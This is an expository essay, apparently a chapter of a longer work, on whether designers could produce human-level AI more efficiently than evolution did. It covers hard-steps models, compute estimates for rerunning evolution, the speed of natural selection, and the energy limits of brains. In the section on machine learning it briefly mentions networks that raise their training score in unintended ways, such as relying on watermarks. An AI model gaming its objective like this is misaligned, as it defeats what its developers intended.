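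In *The Abiogenesis Timescale*, Whitmire (2025) raises another objection, about the origin of life. The physicist Brandon Carter argued in 1983 that life on Earth is no evidence that life starts easily, because we would find ourselves on a planet with life in any case. Whitmire replies that Carter mishandles evidence that was already known. He argues that we should ask how probable life on Earth was before it began, and that it was more probable if life starts easily. This argument would be convincing if someone had chosen the Earth in advance and then checked it for life. But we ask about the Earth only because observers arose here, and if they had arisen elsewhere, they would be asking about another planet.

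### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Even under SSA, other facts about evolution can be informative. The selection effect guarantees only that observers will find the traits their own evolution required. Echolocation, for example, evolved in bats and dolphins but not in our ancestors. If we initially thought it equally likely that echolocation exists on 1 per cent or on 100 per cent of planets with observers, finding it on Earth would make the higher figure 100 times as likely as the lower one.

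Intelligent animals only distantly related to us provide the same kind of evidence. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny wormlike creature with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses have good memories, communicate visually and use tools. The ancestors of crows separated from ours about 300 million years ago. Without training, a captive crow called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook and used it to lift a bucket of food out of a tube. Elephants, whose ancestors separated from ours about 100 million years ago, use tools and can recognise themselves in a mirror. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that the path from early nervous systems to complex learning and tool use was probably not extremely hard.

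The conclusion depends on the assumption that these animals' brains work in a way that evolution could have extended to human intelligence. A chess program beats people at chess, but nobody can turn it into a general reasoner by making it bigger, and an octopus's brain may have similar limits. The evidence is somewhat better for birds. In 2025 a group led by Fernando García-Moreno reported that birds and mammals have similar sensory circuits in the forebrain, but that the neurons form at different times and in different places in the embryo. This suggests that such circuits evolved more than once.

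These animals may also have inherited the same piece of luck. Eyes evolved many times, for example, but they all use light-sensitive proteins called opsins, which the common ancestor already had. That ancestor also had neurons, and if neurons evolved only once, their evolution could have been extremely improbable. In 2014, Leonid Moroz and colleagues argued from the genome of a comb jelly that its nervous system evolved separately from ours, but biologists still dispute this. Crows and elephants may share some later luck too, because their ancestors became far more diverse after an asteroid impact killed most of the dinosaurs 66 million years ago. Octopuses, which live in the sea, are probably a more independent test.

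Humans are the only living animals that do science or build computers. In a set of slides, Shulman gives three possible explanations of the animal evidence: human-level intelligence may evolve fairly easily, it may be a hard step up from the level of a chimpanzee or crow, or the wormlike ancestor may by luck have had a brain that was unusually easy to extend.

The fact that only humans have reached this level is not strong evidence that the last step was hard, because the first species to reach it may prevent others from doing so. Researchers still debate whether modern humans drove the Neanderthals to extinction, according to *A reassessment of the "hard-steps" model for the evolution of intelligent life* (Mills, Macalady and colleagues, 2024). The paper also cites a comparative study that found precursors of every higher human ability in other animals. But precursors don't show that the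 remaining distance is short, so animals provide much better evidence about how hard it is to evolve a crow's intelligence than about how hard it is to get from there to a person's.

### Carter's hard steps

The timing of human evolution is a different kind of evidence. The Earth is about 4.5 billion years old and will probably remain habitable for roughly another billion, so people appeared after about 80 per cent of the available time. Carter thought this was a sign that intelligence is rare. He saw no reason why the average time evolution needs to produce intelligence should be close to the time a planet stays habitable, so it is probably either much shorter or much longer. If it were much shorter, we would expect to find ourselves on a younger Earth, so Carter concluded that it is much longer. In that case, most planets with life never produce intelligence, and the few that do usually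 produce it late.

He attributed the delay to a few "hard steps", each of which would take longer on average than the whole habitable period. If *n* hard steps must happen in order, the chance of completing them all by time *t* is proportional to *t*ⁿ. *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare* (2021) notes that researchers introduced the same model for cancer in 1953, and that data on when cancers occur have confirmed the power law.

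Among planets where intelligence evolves before the habitable period *T* ends, the share that have it by time *t* is therefore (*t*/*T*)ⁿ. For the Earth, *t*/*T* is about 0.8. With seven hard steps, 0.8⁷ or 21 per cent of these planets would have intelligence as early as the Earth did. With 20 steps only about 1 per cent would, and with 100 steps about two in ten billion. Carter originally allowed only one or two hard steps, but he assumed the Earth would stay habitable for another five billion years. His *Five or six step scenario for evolution?* (2007) raised the number.

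This limits the number of hard steps but not their difficulty. The economist Robin Hanson illustrates this with someone who has an hour to open five locks by trial and error. The locks take 0.01, 0.1, 1, 10 and 100 hours on average, and we hear only about people who open all five in time. In one such success, the three slowest locks took 0.249, 0.281 and 0.321 hours. Nobody could tell from these times which lock was the hardest, and even a lock that took a million years on average would take about as long in a successful attempt. A single step could therefore be so hard that human-level intelligence evolves on only one planet in 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

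In the model, a few hard steps spread over the Earth's history would be roughly a billion years apart on average, so two are very unlikely to fall within the six million years since our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees. Shulman and Bostrom infer that this period contains at most one hard step.

Mills and colleagues doubt that there were any hard steps. They examine the five most popular candidates: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells with a nucleus, multicellular animals, and *Homo sapiens*. They accept that these events are spaced fairly evenly, as Carter's model predicts, with an average gap of about 840 million years. But they offer other explanations for why each event seems to have happened only once, which is the usual reason for calling these events improbable.

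Evidence of repeated origins may have disappeared. The ancestor of plants and many algae acquired its photosynthetic structures by absorbing a bacterium more than a billion years ago. Biologists long thought this had happened only once, until they found that an amoeba called *Paulinella* had done something similar 90 to 140 million years ago. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, and if they had lived and died out a billion years ago, palaeontologists would almost certainly not recognise any fossils as evidence of a separate origin. In other cases, the first organisms with a new ability may have filled every available niche, or changed the environment so much that nothing similar could evolve again.

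Carter had written that it was hard to think of any reason for a long delay before people appeared, but Mills and colleagues suggest that the atmosphere first had to gain enough oxygen. People need at least 53 to 59 per cent of today's oxygen level to live somewhere permanently, and an open fire needs about 88 per cent. The atmosphere has reliably had such levels for only about the last 400 million years, or 9 per cent of the Earth's history.

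The paper offers a testable alternative to the hard-steps model but does not claim to have falsified it. The alternative requires that the build-up of oxygen was likely. If it was a fluke, the Earth would still have needed extraordinary luck, but in its geology instead of its biology. Telescopes may eventually help to decide between the two models, because the alternative predicts that oxygen-rich atmospheres are common on older Earth-like planets.

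The dispute matters less for AI than for the search for aliens, because engineers don't have to invent photosynthesis or fill an atmosphere with oxygen. If the hardest step was the origin of complex cells, intelligent life could be extremely rare even if brains evolve fairly easily once such cells exist. The steps that matter most for AI are those that shaped nervous systems and thought.

*Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (Prokopenko, Ay and colleagues, 2026) offers a rival to the account by Mills and colleagues. It proposes that the two great obstacles were the genetic code and symbolic language. Each required a code and a means of interpreting it to develop together, since neither is much use alone. For example, cells translate genes into proteins with molecular machinery that the genes themselves specify. Prokopenko and colleagues model this as a game in which partly successful codes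 are unstable, so small errors can push a population away from a shared code. They describe the idea as a conjecture. Even if language was extremely hard to evolve, engineers don't have to evolve it again, because they can train machines on text that people have already written.

### The cost of rerunning evolution

The version of the argument about artificial evolution also depends on how much computation a rerun would take. Shulman and Bostrom count only the activity of nervous systems, on the assumption that engineers can skip the evolution of cells and metabolism. They start with about 10¹⁹ living insects and give each one the 10⁵ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because most small insects have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, and they multiply by ten to allow for all other animals. They then assume that the rerun compresses a billion years of evolution into one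 year, so the computer has to run 10⁹ times faster than life did:

10²⁵ neurons × cost per neuron × 10⁹ = speed required

The table applies this formula to the costs per neuron that they give.

| Model of a neuron | FLOP/s per neuron | FLOP/s for a one-year rerun |
|---|---|---|
| Simplified model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10³⁴ to 10³⁵ |
| Very simple single neuron | 1,000 | 10³⁷ |
| Hodgkin–Huxley equations | 1.2 million | about 10⁴⁰ |
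| Neuron divided into many compartments | about 10⁹ to 10¹⁰ | about 10⁴³ to 10⁴⁴ |

Shulman and Bostrom give the range as 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one seems to be a mistake. The total would be 10³¹ only if each neuron required a thousandth of an operation per second, or one operation about every 17 minutes. Their least computationally demanding model gives 10³⁴.

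The correction strengthens their conclusion that a century of computing progress at the historical rate would not be enough. The fastest computer when they wrote performed about 10¹⁶ FLOP/s, and they expected speeds to increase tenfold every 6.7 years, or by a factor of about 10¹⁵ in a century. At that rate, computers would come very close to 10³¹ FLOP/s after a century but would still be a thousand times too slow for 10³⁴.

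Ajeya Cotra made a similar estimate in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020), a draft report for Open Philanthropy on the computation needed to train "transformative AI", meaning AI with an impact comparable to the Industrial Revolution. Sempere (2022) quotes her inputs in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*. She starts from nematodes, small worms such as *C. elegans*. About 10²¹ of them are alive at any time, and at 10⁴ FLOP/s each they perform 10²⁵ operations per second. Over the roughly 10¹⁶ seconds since the first neurons, that makes about 10⁴¹ operations.

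Cotra's figure is a total number of operations and Shulman and Bostrom's is a speed, so we have to convert one to compare them. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so a year at 10³⁴ FLOP/s comes to about 3 × 10⁴¹ operations, close to Cotra's total. A year at 10⁴⁴ FLOP/s would come to ten billion times as many. The agreement at the low end is some reassurance about the arithmetic, but both estimates depend on guesses about how much of a neuron's detail matters.

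For comparison, the research organisation Epoch AI estimated that training xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most for any model known at the time. Cotra's total is about 200 trillion times that figure, and no computer that exists or is planned could rerun evolution neuron by neuron. Developers have disclosed little about the computation behind later models, but even if one had used a hundred times as much as Grok 4, Cotra's total would still be about two trillion times larger.

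A literal rerun of evolution could take much more computation. Sempere objects that Cotra counts the computation inside animals but leaves out what it would take to simulate the world they live in. Shulman and Bostrom think that an artificial environment designed to reward reasoning could be much simpler than nature and may also work better. That is plausible, but nobody has shown how simple such an environment could be. Evolution may also have needed luck to produce intelligence. If intelligence evolves on only one planet in a million, engineers would need about a million reruns to have a good chance of success, which would raise the total from 10⁴¹ to 10⁴⁷ operations.

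Human-level AI may need far fewer than 10⁴¹ operations, because natural selection was not directed at intelligence and a deliberate search could avoid much of its waste. Shulman and Bostrom say that the reduction might be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and that they have no good way to choose between these figures. A reduction of 15 orders of magnitude would bring the total down to 10²⁶, less than Grok 4 used, while a reduction of five would leave it at 10³⁶, far out of reach.

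Cotra also considered a much smaller quantity, which Epoch AI describes as the computation one human brain performs as it matures. At Carlsmith's central estimate of 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain performs about 10²⁴ operations in its first 30 years, a few hundred times fewer than Grok 4's training took. This figure is probably too low for a machine that starts from nothing, since a baby's brain begins with whatever evolution has built into it. The two estimates differ by a factor of 10¹⁷, and the computation needed to train a human-level system could lie almost anywhere between them.

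## How design can outpace evolution

How much computation people would need to find a human-level system depends on how much of evolution's waste they can avoid. Natural selection and engineering both search by producing variants, testing them and keeping some. They differ in where the variants come from, how long each test takes and how much it reveals.

### How each search works

In nature, new variants arise regardless of whether they help. A baby has about 70 mutations that neither parent had, most of which have no effect or do slight harm, and sex shuffles the variants the parents already carry. Engineers make changes they expect to help. They are often wrong, but as Bostrom and Sandberg (2008) point out in *The Wisdom of Nature*, they can also start with a goal and work backwards to the changes it requires.

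Designers can test variants faster than evolution can. Evolution needs at least a generation, or about 25 years, to test a human variant, so 200 successive tests would take at least 5,000 years. In the autumn of 1901, Wilbur and Orville Wright tested about 200 model wings in a home-made wind tunnel in roughly two months. Evolution partly makes up for its slowness by running more trials at once than any laboratory has, since each of the roughly 10¹⁹ living animals is a trial of its own genes.

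However, each of those trials provides very little information. Selection acts only through the number of surviving offspring, which depends on eyesight, immunity, temperament and luck combined. A fish with a slightly better eye may die of a parasite before it breeds, and the improvement is lost. The Wrights, by contrast, measured the lift of each wing at a range of angles, so they could learn as much from a bad wing as from a good one.

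Every ancestor of a living animal had to survive and reproduce, so evolution cannot take a working brain apart and rebuild it on a better plan over a thousand generations. Engineers can leave an engine in pieces for months while they rebuild it.

Engineers can also copy a good part from an unrelated product. Manufacturers developed graphics chips for video games, and AI researchers later used the same chips to train neural networks. A mammal can't acquire an octopus's eye in this way. Bacteria are a partial exception, because some of them take up genes from their surroundings. Cohen and Kessler simulated such bacteria in *Recombination dramatically speeds up evolution of finite populations* and found that the uptake greatly accelerated evolution in populations of intermediate size. Their model assumes that the benefits of different genes add up, which makes it easy to combine good parts.

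### Local optima

A search that proceeds by small improvements can get stuck at a local optimum, a design that every small change makes worse, even though a very different design would be better. The left recurrent laryngeal nerve is the standard example. It carries signals from the brain to most of the muscles of the voice box, but first runs down into the chest, passes under the aorta and climbs back up the neck. In a giraffe this route is more than four metres long. The corresponding nerve in fish takes a fairly direct route to the gills, passing behind an artery near the heart. As necks lengthened and the heart moved down into the chest, the artery pulled the nerve down with it. Each generation needed only a slightly longer nerve, whereas a shorter route would have required rearranging major arteries in the embryo.

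The shorter route works. In somewhat under 1 per cent of people, the artery that normally holds down the nerve on the right side develops abnormally, so the nerve goes straight to the voice box and usually functions well.

The vertebrate retina is a more doubtful example. Its light-sensitive cells lie behind several layers of other cells, which light has to pass through first. The nerve fibres run across the front and leave through a hole, causing a blind spot. An octopus has its light-sensitive cells in front and no blind spot.

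The vertebrate arrangement also has benefits. The light-sensitive cells sit against a layer of tissue that feeds them and renews their pigments, with a rich blood supply behind it. In 2007 Kristian Franze and colleagues reported that long cells in the guinea pig's retina act as optical fibres and carry light through the layers in front. At the centre of human vision, those layers are pushed aside. The blind spot is still a disadvantage, but nobody has shown that an octopus's retina would improve human sight.

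Bostrom and Sandberg give the appendix as an example. A smaller appendix is more prone to infection, so selection might be unable to shrink it gradually even if having none would be better. Later research weakens the example by suggesting that the appendix shelters useful gut bacteria. Anyone who calls part of the brain badly designed could likewise be overlooking a useful function, since biologists understand the brain much less well than the gut.

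### How much selection adds in a generation

Some researchers have measured the speed of natural selection in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question. If every couple has four children and only the fitter half survive to breed, selection provides one bit about each child. Robert Worden used this idea to derive a limit in 1995 and defends it in *A Speed Limit for Evolution: Postscript* (2022). If each pair has *N* offspring, a species gains at most about log₂(*N*/2) bits of useful design per generation in the long run, or one bit for four offspring and two bits for eight. All the traits under selection share this gain, so the brain gets only part of it. In *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound*, Yudkowsky also arrives at one bit per generation for mammals and adds that most selection merely removes copying errors.

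The physicist David MacKay reached a very different answer in 1999. In his model a genome has *G* bits, each either good or bad, and an individual's fitness is the number of good ones. The population doubles each generation, then the less fit half dies. If new variants come only from mutation, the population gains up to about one bit per generation. If parents also mix their genes, it can gain on the order of √*G* bits.

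Mixing helps because it keeps producing children who differ from one another. In a random genome of *G* bits, the number of good bits averages *G*/2, with a standard deviation of √*G*/2. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises its average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so one round of selection gains about 0.4√*G* good bits, or about 4,000 for a genome of 10⁸ bits. Sex also lets a child inherit two good mutations that arose in different individuals and would otherwise have to compete.

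Worden objects that fitness is more like a product than a sum. A chain of reactions in a cell needs every one of its enzymes, just as a product is zero if any factor is zero. This is only partly right, because MacKay's model uses fitness just to rank individuals, and a product of positive numbers gives the same ranking as the sum of their logarithms. Multiplication therefore changes little unless a factor can be zero. Worden's objection applies to an organ that does nothing until several parts are in place. MacKay's model better describes a trait such as height, which depends on thousands of genetic differences with small effects.

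Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, prove a more general limit. The gain per generation is at most

*k* × *N* × *C*

where *N* is now the size of the population and *C* measures how much fitness varies within it. The factor *k* is 1 for asexual reproduction and 2 when selection acts on both parents. A sexual population of 10,000 with *C* = 0.01 could therefore gain no more than 200 bits per generation. Its actual gain might be far smaller, because selection also has to maintain what the genome already contains. Hledík and colleagues find that selection is most efficient when it acts weakly on each gene, with up to *N* bits gained for each unit of *C*. Very strong selection gains as little as one bit. They say that earlier limits were so much stricter because the calculations left out chance.

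Part of the disagreement is about what to count. The geneticist Motoo Kimura proposed in 1961 that when a variant spreads from a frequency *p* to the whole population, selection creates log₂(1/*p*) bits of information. A variant that starts in one individual in 1,024 would contribute 10 bits. *How can we measure the information created by natural selection?* (2025) objects that if only two variants are possible, choosing between them can never yield more than one bit. Both figures can be right because they compare the outcome with different baselines. Kimura's baseline is the variant's chance of taking over without selection, which is 1 in 1,024 in this example. The baseline for the one-bit limit is the variant's chance after a very long time with mutation in both directions, when either variant would be equally likely. According to *The contribution of statistical physics to evolutionary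 biology* (2011), Kimura's relation holds very generally for asexual populations but fails when organisms mix their genes.

Worden uses his limit to argue that human brains contain very little design that other primates' brains lack. The rapid growth of the human brain took about two million years. He counts this as 10,000 generations, but at 25 years each it is 80,000. At one bit per generation, evolution could have added at most 80,000 bits, or 10 kilobytes, and Worden thinks only part of that went to the brain. If he is right, a small change in design, combined with a larger brain, produced a very large gain in ability. That would support premise 4, but Hledík and colleagues' limit would permit much more new design, so the genome's speed limit can't settle whether he is right.

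### A new variant in human generations

The time a useful variant takes to spread depends less on definitions. Suppose 0.01 per cent of the copies of a gene are of a new kind, and each one gives its carrier 0.1 per cent more surviving children. The ratio of new copies to old ones starts at 1 to 9,999 and grows by a factor of 1.001 per generation. The two kinds become equally common after

ln 9,999 / ln 1.001 ≈ 9,200 generations

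or 230,000 years. An advantage of 10 per cent would reduce this to fewer than 100 generations. Bostrom and Sandberg give similar times but describe the mutation as recessive, which doesn't fit their figures. A recessive variant helps only people who inherit two copies, and when it is this rare hardly anyone does. With an advantage of 0.1 per cent it would take about ten million generations.

Worden works through a more complicated case, a new sense organ that takes 40 bits to specify. He supposes that it evolves in ten stages, each giving a 2 per cent advantage and taking about 130 generations to spread. The total is 1,300 generations, which would be 32,500 years for people. He assumes that each stage can begin only after the last one has spread. In a sexual species, changes that don't depend on one another can spread at the same time, which is why MacKay gets a faster rate.

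Engineers rarely have to wait a human generation to test a new design. A new version of a chip takes roughly three months to manufacture, so a team could build 100 successive versions in a 25-year generation. Programmers can test many software changes within minutes. Some tests of intelligence are slower, such as whether a system can learn an unfamiliar job from a month's instruction. That may take a month, which would still allow 300 consecutive tests per generation.

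### Why people are not already more intelligent

If greater intelligence is possible, why haven't people already evolved it? Bostrom and Sandberg ask the same question about any proposed improvement to human beings, and call it the evolutionary optimality challenge. *The Evolutionary Optimality Challenge* (Bostrom, Sandberg and van der Merwe, 2021) repeats the warning behind it, that interventions in poorly understood evolved systems often fail or backfire. The challenge has three kinds of satisfactory answer.

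One reason design can outpace evolution is that the trade-offs have changed. The brain makes up 2 per cent of the body's mass but uses about 20 per cent of its energy, or about 60 per cent in newborns. A larger brain also needs a larger head, which has to fit through a birth canal that upright walking keeps narrow. A baby could be born with a smaller head and grow for longer afterwards, but slow maturation was much riskier for hunter-gatherers than it is now.

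None of these constraints matters much to a machine. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, or just over 400 kilocalories a day. A hunter-gatherer with twice the brain would have had to find that much extra food every day, but the same energy from the electricity grid costs 12 pence at 25 pence per kilowatt-hour. A computer doesn't have to be born, and its owner can copy a trained system without training the copy. But greater size may not be enough. Bostrom and Sandberg report a correlation of about 0.33 between brain size and cognitive ability in people, so size accounts for only about 11 per cent of the variation in ability.

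Design can also outpace evolution because engineers can aim for abilities that selection hardly favoured, such as proving theorems. Selection favours traits that lead to more descendants, and a talent for proving theorems probably made little difference to that on the savannah. Bostrom and Sandberg note that hunter-gatherers seem to have needed to count only to five or ten.

The remaining answer is that evolution couldn't reach the improvement. It might have been stuck at a local optimum, lacked the time or had no way to make the right material. Living cells can't produce a titanium skeleton, for instance, however useful one might be. Time is the clearest limit on adaptations for reading. Writing is only about 5,500 years old, or 220 generations, and a variant with a 0.1 per cent advantage would need thousands of generations to spread.

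These answers make it unsurprising that people are no more intelligent than they are, even if greater intelligence is possible, but they don't show how to produce it. Bostrom and Sandberg also warn that if nobody can explain why an improvement failed to evolve, it may have a hidden drawback. An engineer would need to know whether that drawback comes from biology or from thinking itself. A machine avoids the dangers of childbirth, but if considering more possibilities always slows decisions, it will slow a machine's decisions too.

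### Birds and aircraft

Flight is the usual example of design overtaking evolution, and measurements partly support it. In 2022 a young bar-tailed godwit flew 13,560 kilometres from Alaska to Tasmania in 11 days without landing. A juvenile godwit can carry about 200 grams of fat, more than half its weight. If this bird burned 200 grams of fat at 39 kilojoules per gram and weighed 270 grams on average, it used about 2 kilojoules per kilogram of body weight per kilometre. The table compares this figure with those for a large airliner and a small drone.

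| | Bar-tailed godwit | Boeing 787-9 | DJI Mavic 3 drone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight at take-off | about 0.4 kg | up to 254 tonnes | 0.9 kg |
| Speed | about 50 km/h | about 900 km/h | up to 75 km/h |
| Load, apart from fuel | none | about 50 tonnes | a camera |
| Energy per kilogram-kilometre | about 2 kJ | about 1.2 kJ | about 10 kJ |

The airliner's energy figure assumes that it burns 5.6 kilograms of fuel per kilometre and weighs 200 tonnes on average. It flies far faster than any bird, carries far more and uses less energy for its weight. Much of the saving comes from size, because larger flyers generally need less energy per kilogram. The drone, which is closer to the godwit's size, uses about five times as much as the bird. A small aeroplane would use less energy than the drone, which has rotors instead of wings, but the bird is still impressively efficient for its size.

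Engineers wanted to carry heavy loads quickly, and they built aircraft that do this better than birds without first matching birds at everything else. A machine could similarly surpass people at cognitive tasks while using far more energy than a brain.

### Leaves and solar panels

In 2008 Xin-Guang Zhu and colleagues calculated that photosynthesis in most plants can store no more than 4.6 per cent of the energy in sunlight, or 6 per cent in plants such as maize that concentrate carbon dioxide. Crops usually store about 1 per cent over a year. Ordinary solar panels convert about 20 per cent into electricity. A square metre of ground in London receives about 1,000 kilowatt-hours of sunlight a year, from which a panel could produce about 200 kilowatt-hours of electricity and a crop could store about 10.

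This comparison favours the panel because a leaf, unlike a panel, stores its energy. In 2011 Robert Blankenship and colleagues compared plants with panels that use their electricity to split water and store the energy as hydrogen. They estimated an efficiency of about 10 per cent for these panels, still several times that of a crop.

One reason plants do so badly is that rubisco, the enzyme that captures carbon dioxide, sometimes captures oxygen instead, and the plant has to use energy to correct the mistake. Rubisco evolved when the air contained very little oxygen. Billions of years of selection have improved it but haven't eliminated the problem, possibly because changes that make it more selective also tend to make it slower.

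### Where evolution still leads

A leaf also repairs itself. In bright light a plant may replace a vulnerable protein in its photosynthetic machinery within an hour, whereas a solar panel loses about half a per cent of its output each year until someone replaces it. A tree can produce another tree from a seed, air, water and soil, while solar panels come from factories that depend on mines, power stations and human workers. In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann showed in principle how a machine could build a copy of itself. The bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in 20 minutes, but nobody has made a machine that produces all its own parts from raw materials.

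Hands are another example. In 2019 OpenAI trained a robot hand to solve a Rubik's cube, using the equivalent of about 13,000 years of practice in simulation. It succeeded in only a fifth of trials with the hardest scrambles. Robots have improved since, but factories and hospitals still depend on human hands for a lot of delicate work.

These cases weaken any simple inference from aeroplanes to AI. People mention flight because engineers succeeded at it, and someone who compared AI to self-repair instead would expect designers to trail evolution for a long time. Human-level AI doesn't have to repair or reproduce itself, since neither is a cognitive task. Dexterity is partly cognitive, though, because a hand needs skilled control.

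Moravec suggested in 1988 that the mental abilities evolution has refined longest would be the hardest to match. Animals have been seeing and moving for hundreds of millions of years, while abstract reasoning is very recent. If he is right, design should overtake evolution first in mathematics and last in handling objects. This fits the history of computing fairly well, although mathematics is also easier to score, which would produce the same order.

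### Whether machine learning counts as design

The Wright brothers knew why they chose each wing. Developers of a neural network choose its structure, its training data and the score it should improve. But training sets the billions of weights, and nobody fully understands the result. Someone could object that this is just another blind search, so its successes are not evidence for the advantages of design.

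Training, like evolution, proceeds by small steps, but its steps are much better guided because each one moves every weight in a direction that should reduce the error. In a network with a billion weights, finding those directions by altering one weight at a time would take about a billion tests. Backpropagation, the standard method, finds them all with about three times the computation needed to run the network once on the same examples.

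Training also has some of the engineer's other advantages. A training step often takes seconds or less. Developers can abandon a failed network and start again with a different structure, so they don't have to stay at a local optimum. They can copy a trained network in minutes and adapt it to another task. They choose the score used in training, though a network may improve it in ways they didn't intend, as when image-recognition networks rely on watermarks to identify objects.

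Selective breeding is perhaps the closest older parallel. For thousands of years, farmers bred cattle and wheat for their own purposes without knowing what a gene was, and the results often served those purposes better than wild plants and animals did. Premise 4 requires a designer to have better methods than evolution had. Breeders meet this requirement, and people who train networks meet it to an even greater degree. The premise doesn't require the designer to understand every part of the product.

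But designers who understand how a system works can better predict how it will behave in untested conditions. An engineer who understands a bridge can calculate how it will behave under a load it has never carried. Someone who has trained a network mostly has to test it, and has much less basis for predicting what it will do in situations the tests didn't cover.

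## What better materials could add

According to premise 4, a designer has better methods and better materials than evolution had. Evolution had to build brains from living cells, which signal by letting charged atoms through their membranes. Several limits on human thought come from that material, although others may come from how the cells are arranged.

### Speed, size and memory

A neuron needs about a thousandth of a second to recover after firing. In *Brain Efficiency*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, Jacob Cannell puts the highest firing rate at about 1,000 impulses a second and the fastest nerve conduction at about 100 metres a second. The table compares brains with current hardware, including the GB300 NVL72, a rack of 72 AI chips that Nvidia began selling in 2025.

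| | Human brain | Computer hardware in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steps per second | up to about 1,000 impulses per neuron | about 2 billion clock cycles per chip |
| Signal speed | up to 100 m/s, but under 10 m/s in many fibres | about 150,000 km/s in a wire, 200,000 km/s in glass fibre |
| Size | about 1.3 litres | about 1,500 litres for the rack, and owners can link many racks |
| Working memory | about 4 items | up to about a million tokens (roughly 750,000 words) in some language models |
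| Power | about 20 watts | about 130,000 watts for the rack |

The figure for the brain's power consumption is approximate. *Information Thermodynamics* gives 10 to 20 watts for the whole brain, while *Finding a roadmap to achieve large neuromorphic hardware systems* gives about 20 watts for the cortex alone.

A nerve signal travelling at 10 metres a second would take 15 milliseconds to cross 15 centimetres of brain. In that time, light in a glass fibre covers about 3,000 kilometres, roughly the distance from Madrid to Helsinki. A computer spread across a continent could therefore send a signal from end to end in the same time. In a building 300 metres long, the signal would take 1.5 microseconds.

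A chip's clock runs about a million times faster than a neuron can fire, but a computer doesn't necessarily think a million times faster, because each impulse can affect thousands of synapses at once, whereas one clock cycle advances a calculation by only a small step. In 1982 the computer scientists Jerome Feldman and Dana Ballard pointed out that people recognise pictures in about half a second, although each neuron takes several milliseconds to respond. The brain must therefore do it in about a hundred consecutive steps, doing a great deal in parallel at each one. But a computer can use methods that need billions of consecutive steps, which no brain has time for.

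The limit on working memory is less clearly due to the material, and nobody knows exactly why it is so low. In 2001 the psychologist Nelson Cowan put the limit at about four items, but an item can contain a lot. In a study published in 1980, a student increased the number of digits he could repeat from 7 to 79 over more than 200 hours of practice, mostly by grouping them into running times. The comparison with language models is also loose, because they often fail to use details in very long texts.

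### The minimum energy for erasing a bit

The brain uses very little power, whereas the supercomputer that the Blue Brain Project uses to simulate brain tissue draws about 400,000 watts, according to *Information Thermodynamics*. To find out whether engineers could ever do better than the brain, we need to know the least power that physics allows.

The physicist Rolf Landauer identified a minimum in 1961. Suppose a memory cell is equally likely to hold a 0 or a 1, and a machine resets it to 0. Two possible states become one, which lowers the cell's entropy by *k* ln 2, where *k* is Boltzmann's constant. Total entropy cannot fall, so the surroundings must gain at least that much. Releasing heat *Q* at temperature *T* raises their entropy by *Q*/*T*, so

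*Q* ≥ *kT* ln 2

At body temperature, about 310 kelvin, the theoretical minimum energy needed to erase a bit is 1.38 × 10⁻²³ × 310 × 0.693, or about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules. At that limit, twenty watts would be enough for about 6.7 × 10²¹ erasures a second.

Cells can't use energy in amounts as small as the Landauer limit. They get most of their energy from the molecule ATP, and each molecule releases about 8 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, nearly 30 times that limit. According to Carlsmith's report for Open Philanthropy, the brain has at most about 10²⁰ of these molecules available each second. If every operation used at least one, the brain could perform no more than about 10²⁰ operations a second.

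Estimates of how close the brain comes to the limit differ enormously. *Highly energy-efficient information-handling dynamics of the brain* calculates a Landauer limit of 2.37 watts for the brain, which uses about 3 watts for computing and communication. The calculation assumes that a neuron erases information whenever new inputs change its voltage. That limit implies about 9 billion erasures per neuron per second, whereas Cannell assumes that a nerve fibre carries an average of 10 bits a second. Most of the erasures would therefore involve details of the voltage that the neuron never passes on. The paper calls its limit a rough reference.

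Based on measurements of blowflies, *Brain activity and cognition* reaches the opposite conclusion. It says that a fly uses about 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ joules, or 10,000 ATP molecules, per bit of visual information. These figures don't match, because 10,000 ATP molecules release only about 8 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules, but even this lower figure is more than 250,000 times the Landauer limit.

### Cannell's argument that brains are near the practical limit

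Cannell thinks Landauer's minimum is too low for any useful machine. A stored bit needs an energy barrier to stop random heat from changing it. The chance that heat will carry the bit over a barrier of height *E* is roughly e^(−*E*/*kT*). At the Landauer energy this chance is one half, so the bit stores nothing. At 1 electronvolt, which is about 50 times higher, the chance is less than one in 10¹⁶.

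He then treats a wire or nerve fibre as a row of steps about a nanometre long, each using this energy for every bit that passes. That gives about 100 femtojoules (10⁻¹³ joules) per bit per millimetre, or about 10 femtojoules with a lower voltage and error correction. Wires in real chips use similar amounts. By the same method, he calculates that the brain's wiring needs between 0.1 and 1 watt, and its synapses about the same. Since he puts the brain's actual power use at about 10 watts, he concludes that it is within roughly a factor of ten of the minimum for a brain of its size.

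Cannell also uses this argument to explain why brains are slow. If a brain's circuits ran at a million cycles a second instead of a thousand, they would use about 10 kilowatts, and at a billion cycles they would use 10 megawatts. He thinks a very large, slow memory is a better use of a brain's limited energy. The brain also stores information at the synapses, where it does the computing, so it doesn't have to fetch that information from elsewhere. On a chip, fetching two numbers from memory can take about 64,000 times as much energy as adding them, according to *Dendritic nonlinearities mitigate communication costs*.

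*The Brain is Not Close to Thermodynamic Limits on Computation*, a reply to Cannell, objects that a machine erasing a bit can in principle recover most of the energy that held the bit in place, and only *kT* ln 2 has to become heat. On this view, multiplying two 8-bit numbers could take as little as 0.32 electronvolts, compared with about 6,000 in Cannell's estimate. Moving a bit need not take any energy, since a hard drive drifting through space moves its data without using any.

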